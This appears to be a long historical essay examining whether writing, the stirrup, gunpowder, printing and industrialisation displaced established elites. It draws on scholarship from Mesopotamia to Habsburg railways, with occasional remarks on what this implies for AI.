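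The system kept growing for more than a thousand years. Archaeology magazine (2021) reports that more than 100,000 tablets survive from the kingdom that Ur-Namma founded in southern Mesopotamia around 2112 BCE, many of them recording taxes paid to the royal household. The historian Steven Garfinkle told the magazine that scholars can sometimes follow a single sheep through the tax system from tablet to tablet. A king with records like these could hold thousands of officials to account, and so gain power even if his family was already on the throne.

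### Domination or organisation

In *Tristes Tropiques* (1955), the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss observed that writing had appeared alongside cities, empires and social classes, and concluded that early writing mainly helped some people to dominate and enslave others. He recalls handing out paper and pencils to the Nambikwara, a people in Brazil who did not write. Their chief covered a page with scribbles and pretended to read from it while he distributed gifts. This story fits poorly with the idea that writing creates rulers. The man was already chief when he got the pencil, and many of his followers later deserted him, apparently because they saw through the act.

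Jack Goody, a British anthropologist who worked in West Africa, studied the kinds of organisation that writing makes possible. Readers can inspect, sort and correct a written list, which is hard to do with speech. *The Logic of Writing and the Organization of Society* (1986) traces the effects of writing on religion, trade, law and government. Writing helped rulers manage economies based on crops that keep well, but it could also help a merchant enforce a contract or a tenant prove that he had paid his rent. On Goody's account, the effect on elites depends on who learns to write and what they use writing for.

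The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis argued in *Empire and Communications* (1950) that a group that monopolizes a medium of communication holds power until a new medium undercuts it. Clay and stone are durable but heavy, so they suited priests who wanted to preserve a tradition, while lightweight papyrus suited officials who governed distant provinces. People excluded from the established medium have a reason to adopt another, and they may eventually displace the group that controlled the old one.

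James Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, connected writing to grain and taxes in *Against the Grain* (2017). Wheat, barley, rice and maize ripen above ground at a predictable time and store well, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to take. Scott compared the first states to protection rackets. In his account, they forced people to grow grain, took a share, and used writing to record it. If he is right, writing served people who could already use force.

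*The Deep Roots of Writing*, a post on the blog Language Hat, quotes the writer Michael Erard, who objects that bureaucrats cannot take credit for all of writing. He calls it a "layered invention" and points out that humans have made durable marks for at least 100,000 years. The tokens support this. But Scott's argument is about the last layer, the records that could list a population and its taxes, and Erard's point about older marks does little to weaken it.

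Accounting was also less prominent in other places where people developed writing independently. Benati and colleagues cite the historian Juan Carlos Moreno García, who contrasts Mesopotamia's administrative tablets with Egypt's royal tombs and ceremonial writing, and with Maya and Aztec texts glorifying rulers' achievements and families. Scribes there may have kept accounts on materials that rotted. Either way, rulers who could have their achievements carved in stone already had considerable power.

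### Grain, taxes and the order of events

If Scott is right, grain and taxes should come before writing. Opie and Atkinson (2025) tested this with data on 868 cultures in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*. Like the neighbouring societies in the Seshat study, related cultures are not independent cases, so the researchers placed them on a family tree of the world's languages and used a statistical model to estimate when each practice appeared or disappeared along the branches. This let them test, for example, whether grain farmers tended to form states or states tended to take up grain.

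Grain farming most likely came before states, and it predicted the later appearance of taxes. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes, and societies that had formed states did not lose it. Intensive farming, with irrigation and fertiliser, was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. In their summary for general readers, *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, Opie and Atkinson add that vegetables, fruit, roots and tubers tended to disappear as states formed. This would make sense if rulers preferred crops they could tax.

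On this evidence, writing usually arrived where somebody already had enough authority to collect taxes, but this inference is shaky. *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses about the evolution*, a preprint criticising the study, argues that the method cannot identify what caused states to form. Opie and Atkinson themselves warn that a causal reading depends on their model's assumptions and that some results rest on small samples. The method also relies on language trees, which track what peoples inherit from their ancestors, but states and scripts often spread by conquest or imitation. The trees are least informative about the first case, because Sumerian, which Uruk's scribes probably spoke, has no known relatives.

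Economists using other methods have found support for the argument's claim about grain. Mayshar (2019) and his co-authors argue that farming produced complex hierarchies only where people came to rely on cereals, which an emerging elite could easily take. A farmer can leave cassava in the ground until he wants to eat it, but he has to store a grain harvest, which makes it easy for thieves and tax collectors to find. *The Origin of the State*, a summary on the blog Broadstreet, describes one of their tests. They found that early civilisation was less likely to develop far from a place where people first domesticated a crop, but only if that crop was a cereal.

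David Schönholzer and Pieter François disagree with Scott. According to *The Origins of States*, a blog post about their work, they conclude that crop type did not determine where states formed and that elites did not impose states. They found that states emerged faster in rich environments that people could not easily leave. If they are right, the first step in Scott's sequence is wrong, but writing may still have started as a tool for collecting taxes.

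### Did writing strengthen the state?

Even if rulers came first, writing might have given them much more power. The political scientist David Stasavage, whose work Benati and colleagues discuss, estimated in 2021 that writing had about as much effect on whether a society had a state as the suitability of its land for cereals did. Writing seemed to work by making bureaucrats and formal tax collection more likely. But most of his observations are from 1800 to 1950 CE, about five thousand years after Uruk. By then a society could have acquired writing from a missionary or a colonial government, so these cases may differ a good deal from the first societies to use writing.

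Stasavage also found that societies with writing were as likely as others to have a council that shared power with the ruler. This is a little surprising, because Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) argue in *Origins of Early Democracy* that councils arose where rulers didn't know how much revenue they could extract. A ruler who couldn't tell a good harvest from a bad one had to bargain with people who could. Written records should have reduced that need. Perhaps they did in some places, but the comparison gives no sign that writing generally freed rulers from sharing power.

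Benati and colleagues ran their own test with evidence from the right period. They collected data on 32 settlements in Mesopotamia and western Iran for every 50 years between 3450 and 2900 BCE. Their statistical method compares each settlement before and after it adopted writing, while allowing for changes that affected the whole region.

Settlements that adopted writing went on to have more and larger government buildings, more seals showing scenes of authority or administration, and more images of a "priest-king", a bearded man in a net skirt whom archaeologists take for a ruler or chief priest. Writing had no detectable effect on fortifications or metal weapons. These were associated with the simpler numerical tablets that came earlier, so the settlements that adopted writing may already have had them.

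Rule by religious elites predicted which settlements adopted writing after its invention, but size and distance from Uruk did not. Benati and colleagues suggest that northern leaders could rely on kinship to make people keep their promises, while the southern temples organised people who were not related and needed formal records to hold them to their obligations. On this account, existing elites adopted writing because it suited the way they already governed.

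When the researchers controlled for religious rule and other likely causes of adoption, nearly all the apparent effects of writing disappeared, leaving only the effect on seals. That effect is weak evidence of stronger government, because officials used seals and tablets in the same offices and excavators are likely to find them together. The researchers think religious elites may have adopted writing and become more effective because of it. But the results are equally compatible with temples building large halls and keeping written accounts for the same underlying reason. The study is a working paper covering 32 settlements, so it cannot resolve the question.

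*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the same link between writing and larger government buildings in Mesopotamia. It includes writing in a list of technologies that mostly helped the powerful at first. The essayist got the list from ChatGPT and admits to having asked it a leading question. Temples and palaces probably did benefit from writing before most people did. But the essay's claim is about who gained, so it gives no reason to expect that AI will bring new people to power.

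### Inca cords

In the early sixteenth century the Inca governed perhaps ten million people in the Andes without writing in the usual sense. Their officials kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords hanging from a main cord. The position of a knot gave its value. To record 347, a keeper would tie three knots near the top of a cord, four further down, and a long knot with seven turns at the bottom. A bare stretch of cord stood for zero.

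Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine (2005) studied a group of khipus from Puruchuco, near Lima, and found that figures on some added up to figures on others. They suggested that local keepers passed totals up to their superiors, or that superiors sent down demands for labour that the keepers then divided. Either would be the same kind of bookkeeping as the ration account.

The Asante kingdom, in what is now Ghana, also became large without developing its own script. Lévi-Strauss knew that the Inca and several African peoples had built empires without writing, but argued that such empires did not last. The Inca empire was only about a century old when the Spanish destroyed it, so nobody can say how long it would have lasted.

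These cases show that a large state does not need writing, though it may still need records of some kind. The Inca had excellent ones. Records did not always serve the rulers. In 1561 local lords from the Jauja valley in Peru used their knotted cords in a Spanish court to itemise what they had given the conquistadors and to claim repayment.

### When the palaces burned

Greece had writing, lost it, and went without it for about four centuries. Clerks in the palaces of the Mycenaean nobles kept accounts on unbaked clay tablets, in a script called Linear B. After Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952, scholars found that nearly all the tablets dealt with matters such as land, wool, rations and offerings. Most of the tablets survive because the fires that destroyed the palaces hardened the clay.

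Linear B disappeared along with the palaces around 1200 BCE. This is close to an experiment on the power of scribes, because if writing had given the clerks power of their own, some of them should have carried on without the palaces, working for merchants or local chiefs. Greeks might have kept writing on materials that have since perished, but no trace of Linear B appears on the pottery and stone of the following centuries. The clerks' skill seems to have had no value without an institution that needed accounts.

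The titles of officials follow a similar pattern. *Wanax*, the title for the ruler of a palace, largely vanished from political life. *Basileus*, which in the tablets belonged to a fairly minor local figure, survived and later became the Greek word for a king. So the palace elite fell, and the men who rose afterwards seem to have had local standing that didn't depend on the archives.

In Mesopotamia, by contrast, scribes outlasted many governments. Ur-Namma's kingdom fell about a century after he founded it, but later rulers also needed accounts and kept employing people who could write them. Scholars in Babylon were still writing cuneiform in the first century CE, about six hundred years after the city lost its last native king. They survived as specialists under a long series of foreign rulers, without becoming rulers themselves.

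### Did the alphabet weaken the scribes?

The alphabet is the best early test of Innis's theory. Cuneiform had several hundred signs and took years to learn, while the Phoenician alphabet had 22 letters. If scribes owed their position to a difficult script, an easy one should have undermined them. In 1963, Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt made the related argument that the alphabet spread literacy widely enough in Greece to encourage democracy and critical thought.

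Some evidence from Greece suggests that writing was not confined to a ruling class. The earliest Greek alphabetic inscriptions include names and verses scratched on cups and jugs, which are clearly not palace accounts. In the fifth century BCE, Athenians could vote to exile a politician by scratching his name on a piece of broken pottery, so many citizens must have been able to write or known someone who could.

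But archaeologists found 190 such pieces in a well near the Acropolis, all bearing the name of the general Themistocles and written by only about fourteen people. Somebody had evidently prepared the votes in advance, perhaps for voters who could not write. The historian William Harris estimated in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that no more than about 10 to 15 per cent of the population of classical Attica could read and write. Sparta also used the alphabet but did not become a democracy.

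The timing is an even bigger problem. People in Egypt and the Sinai were using early alphabetic signs before 1500 BCE, about a thousand years before Athenian democracy, yet kings and scribes in the Near East kept their positions. When the Assyrian and Persian empires later adopted Aramaic, which was written in an alphabet, they trained scribes to write it. These scribes gradually took work from cuneiform specialists but served the same kings.

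Literacy could also spread without an alphabet. In about 1900 BCE, the merchants of Assur who carried tin to Anatolia wrote many of their own letters in cuneiform, using only a fraction of its signs. Benati and colleagues note that private archives multiplied in Mesopotamia after 2000 BCE as merchants and other people outside the ruling elite began to write. Demand for writing probably mattered at least as much as the number of signs. Merchants had a good reason to learn a difficult script because they needed to send instructions to partners hundreds of miles away, whereas peasants had little use for even an easy one. The alphabet shows that a medium can spread beyond the specialists who once controlled it, as book production spread beyond copyists after printing, but it is poor evidence that such a change brings down rulers.

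### The scribes and their employers

Scribes and rulers were separate groups, and much of the confusion about writing and power comes from treating them as one. Writing created the occupation of scribe. In early Mesopotamia few people could read and fewer could write. According to Benati and colleagues, a scribe trained for years, probably at the palace's expense, and then worked for the palace.

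Being a scribe had advantages. *The Satire of the Trades*, an Egyptian text that schoolboys copied, describes the miseries of the potter, the weaver and the farmer, and promises that a scribe will be free of such work. A scribe could also cheat his superiors, since many kings could not read the accounts they relied on. Shulgi, Ur-Namma's son, commissioned hymns that boasted of his skill at writing, which suggests that the skill was unusual in a king.

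Yet few scribes seem to have come from poor families. Samuel Noah Kramer's *History Begins at Sumer* describes a study of about 500 scribes from around 2000 BCE who recorded their fathers' occupations. The fathers were governors, temple administrators, army officers, priests and other prosperous men. Writing gave their sons a new way to keep the family's position but did little to change which families held power.

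A king could dismiss a scribe and hire another, and the dismissed scribe had no army or grain of his own. A few senior scribes held enough office and authoritative knowledge to count as part of an elite, but they depended on the ruler for their positions. It will also matter how much professional workers depend on the companies that supply them with AI.

Imperial China came closest to forming an elite through writing. The government expanded its written examinations under the Song dynasty, from 960 CE, and men from outside the old aristocracy rose to high office by passing them. Benati and colleagues cite research by Stasavage and two co-authors that connects China's large bureaucracy with woodblock printing, since cheaper books widened the pool of candidates. But the examinations may not have displaced the aristocrats. Nicolas Tackett argues in *The Destruction of the Medieval Chinese Aristocracy*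 (2014) that the great families were still dominant in the late ninth century, when rebels captured the capitals and killed many of them. The old elite was gone before the Song examiners began choosing new officials in large numbers.

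## Did gunpowder and printing displace established elites?

Guns appeared in Europe in the 1320s, and Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Popular histories often credit guns with ending the power of feudal lords, and the press with breaking the power of the Catholic Church. Many historians distrust claims of this kind, partly because of a long argument about a much simpler device, the stirrup.

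### The stirrup and feudalism

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup produced feudalism, in which a lord granted land to a warrior in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. In White's account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel realised in the 730s that a rider braced by stirrups could strike much harder with a lance than before. Such riders needed warhorses, equipment and long training, so Charles gave them land to pay for these. Over the next two generations, his successors spread both stirrups and feudalism across much of Europe.

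Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton accused White of "technical determinism" in a 1963 review. Sawyer, who wrote the part about the stirrup, argued that it made new ways of fighting possible but not inevitable, so it could not by itself explain why anyone adopted them. White had conceded this when he wrote in his book that a new device "merely opens a door". But he also wrote that few inventions had had "so catalytic an influence on history", and people remembered that claim instead. Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, credits two 1970 articles, by Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach, with discrediting most of White's evidence.

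The dates turned out to be wrong in both directions, since stirrups arrived earlier and spread more slowly than White thought. Penn, Russell and Wilson (2021), in *On the Roman-Byzantine adoption of the stirrup once more*, date the Byzantine army's adoption of stirrups to the late sixth century, well over a century before Charles is supposed to have seen their potential. Excavators have found only a handful of stirrups from the empire in this period, so the details could still change. Some Franks also had stirrups before Charles, but not many. Hemming, in *Spread*, reports that of about 700 warriors' graves from the late seventh century in the eastern Frankish lands, 135 contained cavalry equipment and only 13 contained stirrups. Iron rusts and burial customs varied, so graves probably understate the number, but pictures also suggest a slow change. KPU's *The Pictorial Evidence* describes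 a Frankish manuscript from about 800 to 825 in which two of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse have stirrups and two don't. Even in the Bayeux Tapestry, from the late eleventh century, Norman horsemen often throw their lances or stab overhand with them, rather than using the technique White thought had changed society three centuries earlier.

Sloan (1994), in *The Stirrup Controversy*, points out that societies outside France had armoured cavalry with stirrups after 700 but no feudal system, and that armoured cavalry had fought effectively without stirrups long before then. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups and still fought the Normans on foot at Hastings in 1066.

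Experiments have also weakened the case for the mechanism. In the 1980s Peter Connolly reconstructed a four-horned Roman saddle, and Ann Hyland, a historian and experienced rider, found that it held her securely enough to use a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured the force of lance blows and found that stirrups added less than 30 per cent, whereas fifteenth-century saddles and lance rests doubled the energy reaching the target. If harder blows had created feudalism, the later equipment should have caused an even bigger upheaval.

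Sloan also suggests that White may have had the causation backwards. A Frankish leader who relied on a small band of strong men would naturally give them the best equipment for fighting as individuals, whatever it was. In a related argument, the military historian Stephen Morillo says that foot soldiers can stop a cavalry charge if they hold their ranks, but that teaching them to do so takes a government that can assemble and drill large numbers of men. Where governments were weak, as in much of early medieval Europe and in medieval Japan, local landowners who grew up riding and fighting dominated by default.

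White argues that ordinary free men who had fought on foot lost their standing to landed horsemen within two or three generations. But the rise of the mounted warrior took about four centuries, and the stirrup seems to have played only a small part. A steadier seat is a structural consequence of stirrups because it follows from how they work, whereas granting land in return for service was contingent on kings having land to give and few other ways of paying an army. Hemming quotes a 2021 textbook that still attributes the rise of knights and vassals to the arrival of the stirrup.

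### Gunpowder and the military revolution

Nobody doubts that guns changed war, so the case for gunpowder has a firmer starting point. In a 1955 lecture, the historian Michael Roberts introduced the idea of a "military revolution", which he dated to between 1560 and 1660. He emphasised drilled infantry with muskets. Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) shifted the emphasis to fortresses, which bears more directly on what happened to nobles.

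Medieval castles had tall, thin walls that were good against ladders but vulnerable to cannon. When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494, his guns took the fortress of Monte San Giovanni in eight hours, although it had reportedly once withstood a seven-year siege. Italian engineers responded with low, thick ramparts and angled bastions, from which the defenders' cannon could cover every stretch of wall. An attacker now had to surround the fortress and starve it out, which could take tens of thousands of men many months. By Parker's count, the French army grew from about 40,000 men in the 1470s to about 400,000 in the first decade of the eighteenth century. Governments had to raise taxes, borrow heavily and hire officials to pay for armies of this size.

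A lord who had once defied his king from behind his own walls could afford neither the new fortifications nor an army to relieve them. Even Siena, a rich city, could not afford both. It began an ambitious programme of bastions in the early 1550s, spent so much on it that too little money was left for troops, and surrendered in 1555.

The timing is a problem for this argument, as it was for White's. The French crown had a permanent tax and a standing army by the 1440s, half a century before Charles VIII took his guns to Italy, and the army's core was heavy cavalry, largely nobles. English kings ran national courts and raised national taxes long before anyone in Europe had a gun. The historian Jeremy Black argues that stronger governments made large modern armies possible, which reverses much of Parker's sequence. Mounted nobles had also begun losing to infantry who had no guns. At Courtrai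 in 1302, Flemish townsmen armed with pikes and heavy clubs destroyed a French army led by knights.

The more serious objection is that the nobles remained an elite, as officers of the new armies. In Prussia about nine in ten officers were still nobles in 1806, and a French rule of 1781 required most new officers to prove four generations of nobility. Some tax money also went back to local elites. William Beik found that a good part of the taxes collected under Louis XIV in Languedoc, in southern France, went to the province's own nobles and office-holders. Many noble families gave up private war and received a share of the king's revenue in return, which may well have been a good bargain.

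Gunpowder armies did help form one new elite in France. To pay for its wars, the crown sold offices in the courts and the treasury, and the more important ones made their holders nobles. Many of the buyers came from families of merchants and lawyers, and by the seventeenth century their descendants were among the most powerful people in the country. The steps from cannon to expensive wars to the sale of offices are easy to trace, but the last one depended on a way of raising money that other states used much less.

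Elsewhere the same weapons had different effects. Polish armies used guns and fought large wars, but the nobles controlled taxation through their parliament and kept the king weak until Poland's neighbours divided the country in the late eighteenth century. Portuguese traders introduced matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and warlords used them in the wars that unified the country. The samurai then governed it for another two and a half centuries, many of them as officials who rarely fought.

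The Mamluks, who look like the best example of gunpowder destroying an elite, lost their independence because of guns but kept their place in the elite for almost three hundred years afterwards. They were a caste of cavalrymen, recruited as slaves, who had ruled Egypt and Syria since the thirteenth century. The historian David Ayalon argued that they despised handguns as unfit for horsemen, and that this left them vulnerable to the Ottomans, who had plenty of guns and conquered them in 1516 and 1517. The Mamluk governor of Aleppo also helped the Ottomans by changing sides. The Ottomans kept many Mamluks on to help run Egypt, and by the eighteenth century men from Mamluk households dominated the province again. Their power ended only after 1811, when Egypt's governor, Muhammad Ali, invited their leaders to a ceremony in Cairo and had them massacred.

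Between about 1450 and 1700, great lords in much of western Europe lost the power to make war on their own kings, while kings and their officials gained power. This was a real change, but there was far less displacement than the popular story implies, because a family that exchanged its castle for the command of a regiment was still in the elite. Cannon themselves made tall walls vulnerable and expensive to replace, but who paid for the new fortresses and who commanded the armies depended on politics in each country.

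### Printing and the growth of cities

Two economists have used data on individual cities to test the effects of printing. Both faced the problem that printers preferred to settle in large towns with plenty of customers. A city with a press might therefore have grown, or turned Protestant, even without printing.

Both papers use a city's distance from Mainz to try to get around this. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast type, and the craft spread outwards in rough circles as they and their assistants moved away. Towns near Mainz were therefore more likely to get an early press, for a reason that had little to do with their prospects. If those towns also did better after 1450, but not before, printing is a plausible cause.

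Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, identified 205 cities that had a press by 1500, about 11 per cent of the historic cities in the countries he covered. Their populations grew about 20 percentage points more than those of other cities between 1500 and 1600. Controlling for differences such as size, access to the sea or a river, and whether the city was a capital or had a university left an advantage of 0.19 log points. That would make a city with an early press about 21 per cent larger by 1600 than a similar city without one. In the century before 1500, the cities that got presses had grown no faster than the rest. Dittmar's headline figure, that press cities grew 60 per cent faster than similar cities in the sixteenth century, compares growth rates and does not mean that they became 60 per cent larger.

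Dittmar thinks much of the benefit came from practical books for merchants. Printers produced hundreds of manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and commercial law between 1480 and 1550. The earliest known printed mathematics book, from Treviso in 1478, covered the arithmetic of trade. Books were heavy and spoiled in the damp, so they were cheaper and easier to find in the cities where they were printed. Consistent with this, most of the extra growth was in ports, where merchants could benefit most from better commercial skills.

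Dittmar's data are good evidence that printing mattered economically, but only indirect evidence about elites, because they don't cover who governed. Merchants presumably gained some influence as their cities grew. Thomas Platter, a printer and professor, wandered Europe penniless before he started school at 18, and died wealthy.

### Printing and the Reformation

A 1998 RAND forecast relied on the printing press to predict the effects of the internet. The usual example of printing displacing an elite is the Catholic Church's losses in the Reformation. Towns that accepted the Reformation generally took away the clergy's old privileges and then confiscated or destroyed the Church's wealth.

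Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. A working version, Rubin (2012), estimated the difference at 52.1 points by 1530, 43.6 by 1560 and 28.7 by 1600. Rubin suggests that presses helped the Reformation spread at first, but that politics became more important in deciding which cities stayed Protestant. Short pamphlets were cheap and easy to hide, and preachers could read them aloud to people who couldn't read.

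These large estimates depend on comparing cities by their distance from Mainz. When Rubin simply compared cities across Europe, those with presses were, if anything, less likely to turn Protestant. After he adjusted for population and whether a city governed itself under the emperor, the association became positive but not statistically significant. Mainz is also surrounded by self-governing cities and small principalities, where a religious revolt was more likely to survive even without printing. Rubin accounted for this by comparing cities within the same region and including their distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, the two main centres of the Reformation. I find his result credible, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the effect.

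Italy shows that printing alone was not enough to displace the Church. By Dittmar's count, 56 Italian cities had a press by 1500, compared with 40 in Germany, and Venice was the printing capital of Europe, yet Italy stayed Catholic. Andrew Pettegree and Matthew Hall warn in *The reformation and the book* that historians have based their view of printing and Protestantism on Germany, and that it may not hold for the rest of Europe. The Church had also lost most of its land in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, before the printing press. Followers of the reformer Jan Hus took it in the 1420s and 1430s.

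For over sixty years the Church was one of the printers' best customers. It ordered service books, papal decrees and indulgences, the documents offering relief from punishment for sin that Martin Luther attacked in 1517. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, found that religious printing in German rose sharply immediately after 1517, in Catholic cities as well as Protestant ones. The presses had hardly changed, but Luther and his opponents had found a new use for them, so the Reformation influenced printing as well as the other way round.

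In the Protestant areas of the German lands, the Catholic clergy lost power within about forty years, between 1517 and the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, which let most princes choose their territory's religion. Most of the princes and city councils who gained from this were already in power, although in some northern ports wealthy citizens with little political influence used the Reformation to challenge the established families. As Qadri and colleagues argue, the split in the Church was a contingent consequence of printing. Emperor Charles V outlawed Luther in 1521, and Luther's writings might have circulated for a much shorter time if the ruler of Saxony hadn't hidden him in a castle.

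### Does printing make books reliable?

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case for printing as a cause of change in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that before print, scholars spent much of their effort preserving texts, because every copyist introduced new errors. With print, people in different cities could study the same page, table or map, notice its mistakes and write to the printer, who could correct the next edition. Knowledge could therefore accumulate instead of decaying. Eisenstein also thought printers' workshops mattered because scholars, merchants and craftsmen worked together there. On her account, authority moved from the people who kept and copied manuscripts to those who could compare many books and add to them.

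Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were unreliable. Printers pirated one another's books, altered texts and made corrections partway through a print run, so copies of the same edition differed. No two copies of the First Folio, the 1623 collection of Shakespeare's plays, were identical. A reader in seventeenth-century London couldn't trust a book just because it was printed. In Johns's account, people made print trustworthy over many decades through booksellers' reputations, the rules of the Stationers' Company (which regulated the London book trade) and bodies such as the Royal Society that vouched for what they published.

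A Bible printed in 1631 illustrates his argument. Its printers left out the word "not", so one of the Ten Commandments read "Thou shalt commit adultery". The press reproduced the error in copy after copy, faster than any scribe could have. The authorities fined the printers and tried to recall the copies.

Eisenstein and Johns debated the matter in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, though they were partly talking about different things. Eisenstein compared print with manuscripts over several centuries, while Johns described what printers and readers did in one city. Eisenstein is probably right that printing made it much easier for astronomers across Europe to correct the same tables. But Johns's evidence weakens one of the clearest examples of a structural consequence, since even producing identical texts depended partly on people who checked the work and punished bad printers.

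Who gained power from printing depends partly on whether the press itself or institutions made books reliable. If the press did, authority over knowledge should have spread to anyone who could buy a press. If institutions did, some of that authority went to the people who ran them. The members of the Royal Society and the leading London booksellers seem to have benefited in this way, over roughly a century. Scribes lost less at first than one might expect. Rubin notes Johns's finding that scribal culture lasted well over a century after the press arrived.

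### Korea, China and the Ottoman Empire

East Asia had printing first, so if printing tended to bring down elites wherever it spread, it should have done so there. Chinese printers were using carved wooden blocks by the eighth century, and the artisan Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s. Most printers still preferred blocks, since a set of Chinese type needed thousands of different characters. The oldest surviving book printed with movable metal type is Korean and dates from 1377.

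| | Who lost power | Who gained power | Over how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant German lands | Catholic clergy | Princes and city councils | About 40 years from 1517 |
| China | No group that printing clearly displaced | Scholarly families who could now afford books | Several centuries from about 950 |
| Korea | No established elite | The court and the officials already in power | At least three centuries from 1403 |
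| Ottoman Empire | Religious scholars, but mostly for other reasons | Reforming officials | Mainly the nineteenth century |

Korea had both metal type and an easy alphabet before Gutenberg sold his first Bible, but its elite lost very little power. King Taejong set up a royal type foundry in 1403. The court printed Confucian classics, laws and histories, often in runs of a few hundred copies or fewer, and gave most of them to officials and schools. In the sixteenth century, some officials proposed opening public bookshops, but their proposals failed. King Sejong had introduced an alphabet simple enough for almost anyone to learn in 1446, but the yangban, the class of families that supplied most officials, kept writing in Chinese and stayed in power.

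In China, by contrast, commercial publishers were free to sell to the public and did so on a large scale. By the late sixteenth century they offered novels, medical handbooks and guides to the civil service examinations. Cheap books widened the pool of candidates, but until the examinations ended in 1905, candidates still had to study texts that the government had chosen, and those who succeeded joined the existing system.

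The Ottoman Empire had presses early but used them little. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew in Istanbul by the 1490s, but Ibrahim Müteferrika did not get permission to print in Turkish, in Arabic letters, until 1727. Many books say that sultans had banned such printing under pain of death, though the historian Kathryn Schwartz has shown that the evidence for a ban is weak. Printing may have been rare because there were few buyers. Müteferrika printed only seventeen works between 1729 and 1742, and not all the copies sold. Religious scholars did lose control of much of the law and education in the nineteenth century, but mainly because reforming governments built new courts and schools.

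Rulers' interests may also explain part of the delay. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin compared the Ottoman Empire's slow adoption of printing with its quick adoption of guns. They argue that guns made a sultan stronger, while mass printing threatened the religious scholars whose support made his rule legitimate in his subjects' eyes, so he had little reason to encourage printing. If they are right, for almost three centuries sultans protected the elite that printing might have displaced, because they needed its support.

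Most of the variation in religion among Rubin's European cities comes from the Holy Roman Empire, where hundreds of princes and cities governed their own territories and a printer in trouble with one ruler could move a few miles to another. His estimate therefore measures the effect of a press where authority was already divided. In Korea, the king controlled the main foundry, so nobody had a comparable chance to use its type to print against him.

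## What did industrialisation do to elites and workers?

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the later eighteenth century, when manufacturers began using spinning machines, steam engines and new ways of making iron. Elites and workers experienced it differently, though writers on AI often ask who won and who lost as if the two groups had the same experience. The landowners who governed Britain remained its richest people for about a century after the first cotton mills opened, while many workers waited decades for a noticeable rise in pay. Elsewhere in Europe, some rulers tried to keep factories and railways out.

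### Political losers

Ottoman sultans may have neglected printing because it threatened the scholars who supported them. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, offers a general theory of this behaviour. It distinguishes people who lose income because of a new technology from people who lose political power, and argues that only people who hold power and expect to lose it have both a motive and the means to block the technology. A weaver who loses income may want to stop a machine but has no means of doing so. A ruler who keeps his power has little reason to stop it, even if he loses some income, because he can tax whoever gets rich from it.

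The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, had reason to resist mechanisation but lacked the power to stop it. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models a ruler who decides whether to allow a technology that would make the country richer. His subjects then decide whether to replace him. He has some advantage over any rival, such as loyal officials, but the technology may erode it by creating new fortunes or crowded cities. In an invented example, railways raise a ruler's income from 100 to 120 but halve his advantage over rivals, so he would earn more if he kept power but be more likely to lose it.

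| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power without railways | Chance with railways | Expected income without railways | Expected income with railways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly contested | 60% | 55% | 60 | 66 |
| In between | 90% | 70% | 90 | 84 |
| Secure | 100% | 100% | 100 | 120 |

The contested ruler and the secure ruler both build railways. The contested ruler has so little advantage that railways can hardly reduce it, and the secure ruler can lose half of his and still be safe. The ruler in between refuses them because the extra income doesn't make up for tripling his chance of losing power. Acemoglu and Robinson also predict more blocking where power is worth more to the ruler. A foreign threat should reduce blocking, because a ruler who keeps his country backward may lose a war and, as a result, his throne.

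### Britain, Russia and Austria-Hungary

Railways are a convenient test because a government was very unlikely to overlook them. In 1850 the United States had more than 14,000 kilometres of track and Russia had about 500.

Tsar Nicholas I had good reason to fear a revolt, since army officers had rebelled in 1825 on the day his troops were to swear loyalty to him. His finance minister, Egor Kankrin, argued that railways encouraged needless travel, and in 1849 the government restricted new factories in Moscow because it feared a large population of workers there. Russia then lost the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 against Britain and France. The next tsar freed the serfs and encouraged railway building, and by 1900 Russia had more than 50,000 kilometres of line. This sequence fits the prediction about foreign threats well, although the earlier blocking was incomplete, since Nicholas approved a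 railway from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1842 over Kankrin's objections.

Austria-Hungary, which was the Austrian Empire until 1867, fits less well. According to a well-known story, Emperor Francis I refused a steam railway because it might bring revolution into the country. The line from Linz to Budweis, which opened in 1832, used horses. But Francis died in 1835, and within about a year the government had licensed a steam railway north from Vienna. By 1850 the empire had well over 1,000 kilometres of track. The historian David Good argued in *The Economic Rise of the Habsburg Empire* (1984) that growth in the empire's western lands began before the revolutions of 1848. If he is right, the rulers delayed industry but did not stop it.

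British landowners mostly welcomed the new technology. They dominated both houses of Parliament and owned much of the coal and urban land that industry needed. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines towards Manchester. Some landowners fought railways that would cross their parks, but many settled for a good price. Parliament passed more than 200 railway acts in 1846 alone.

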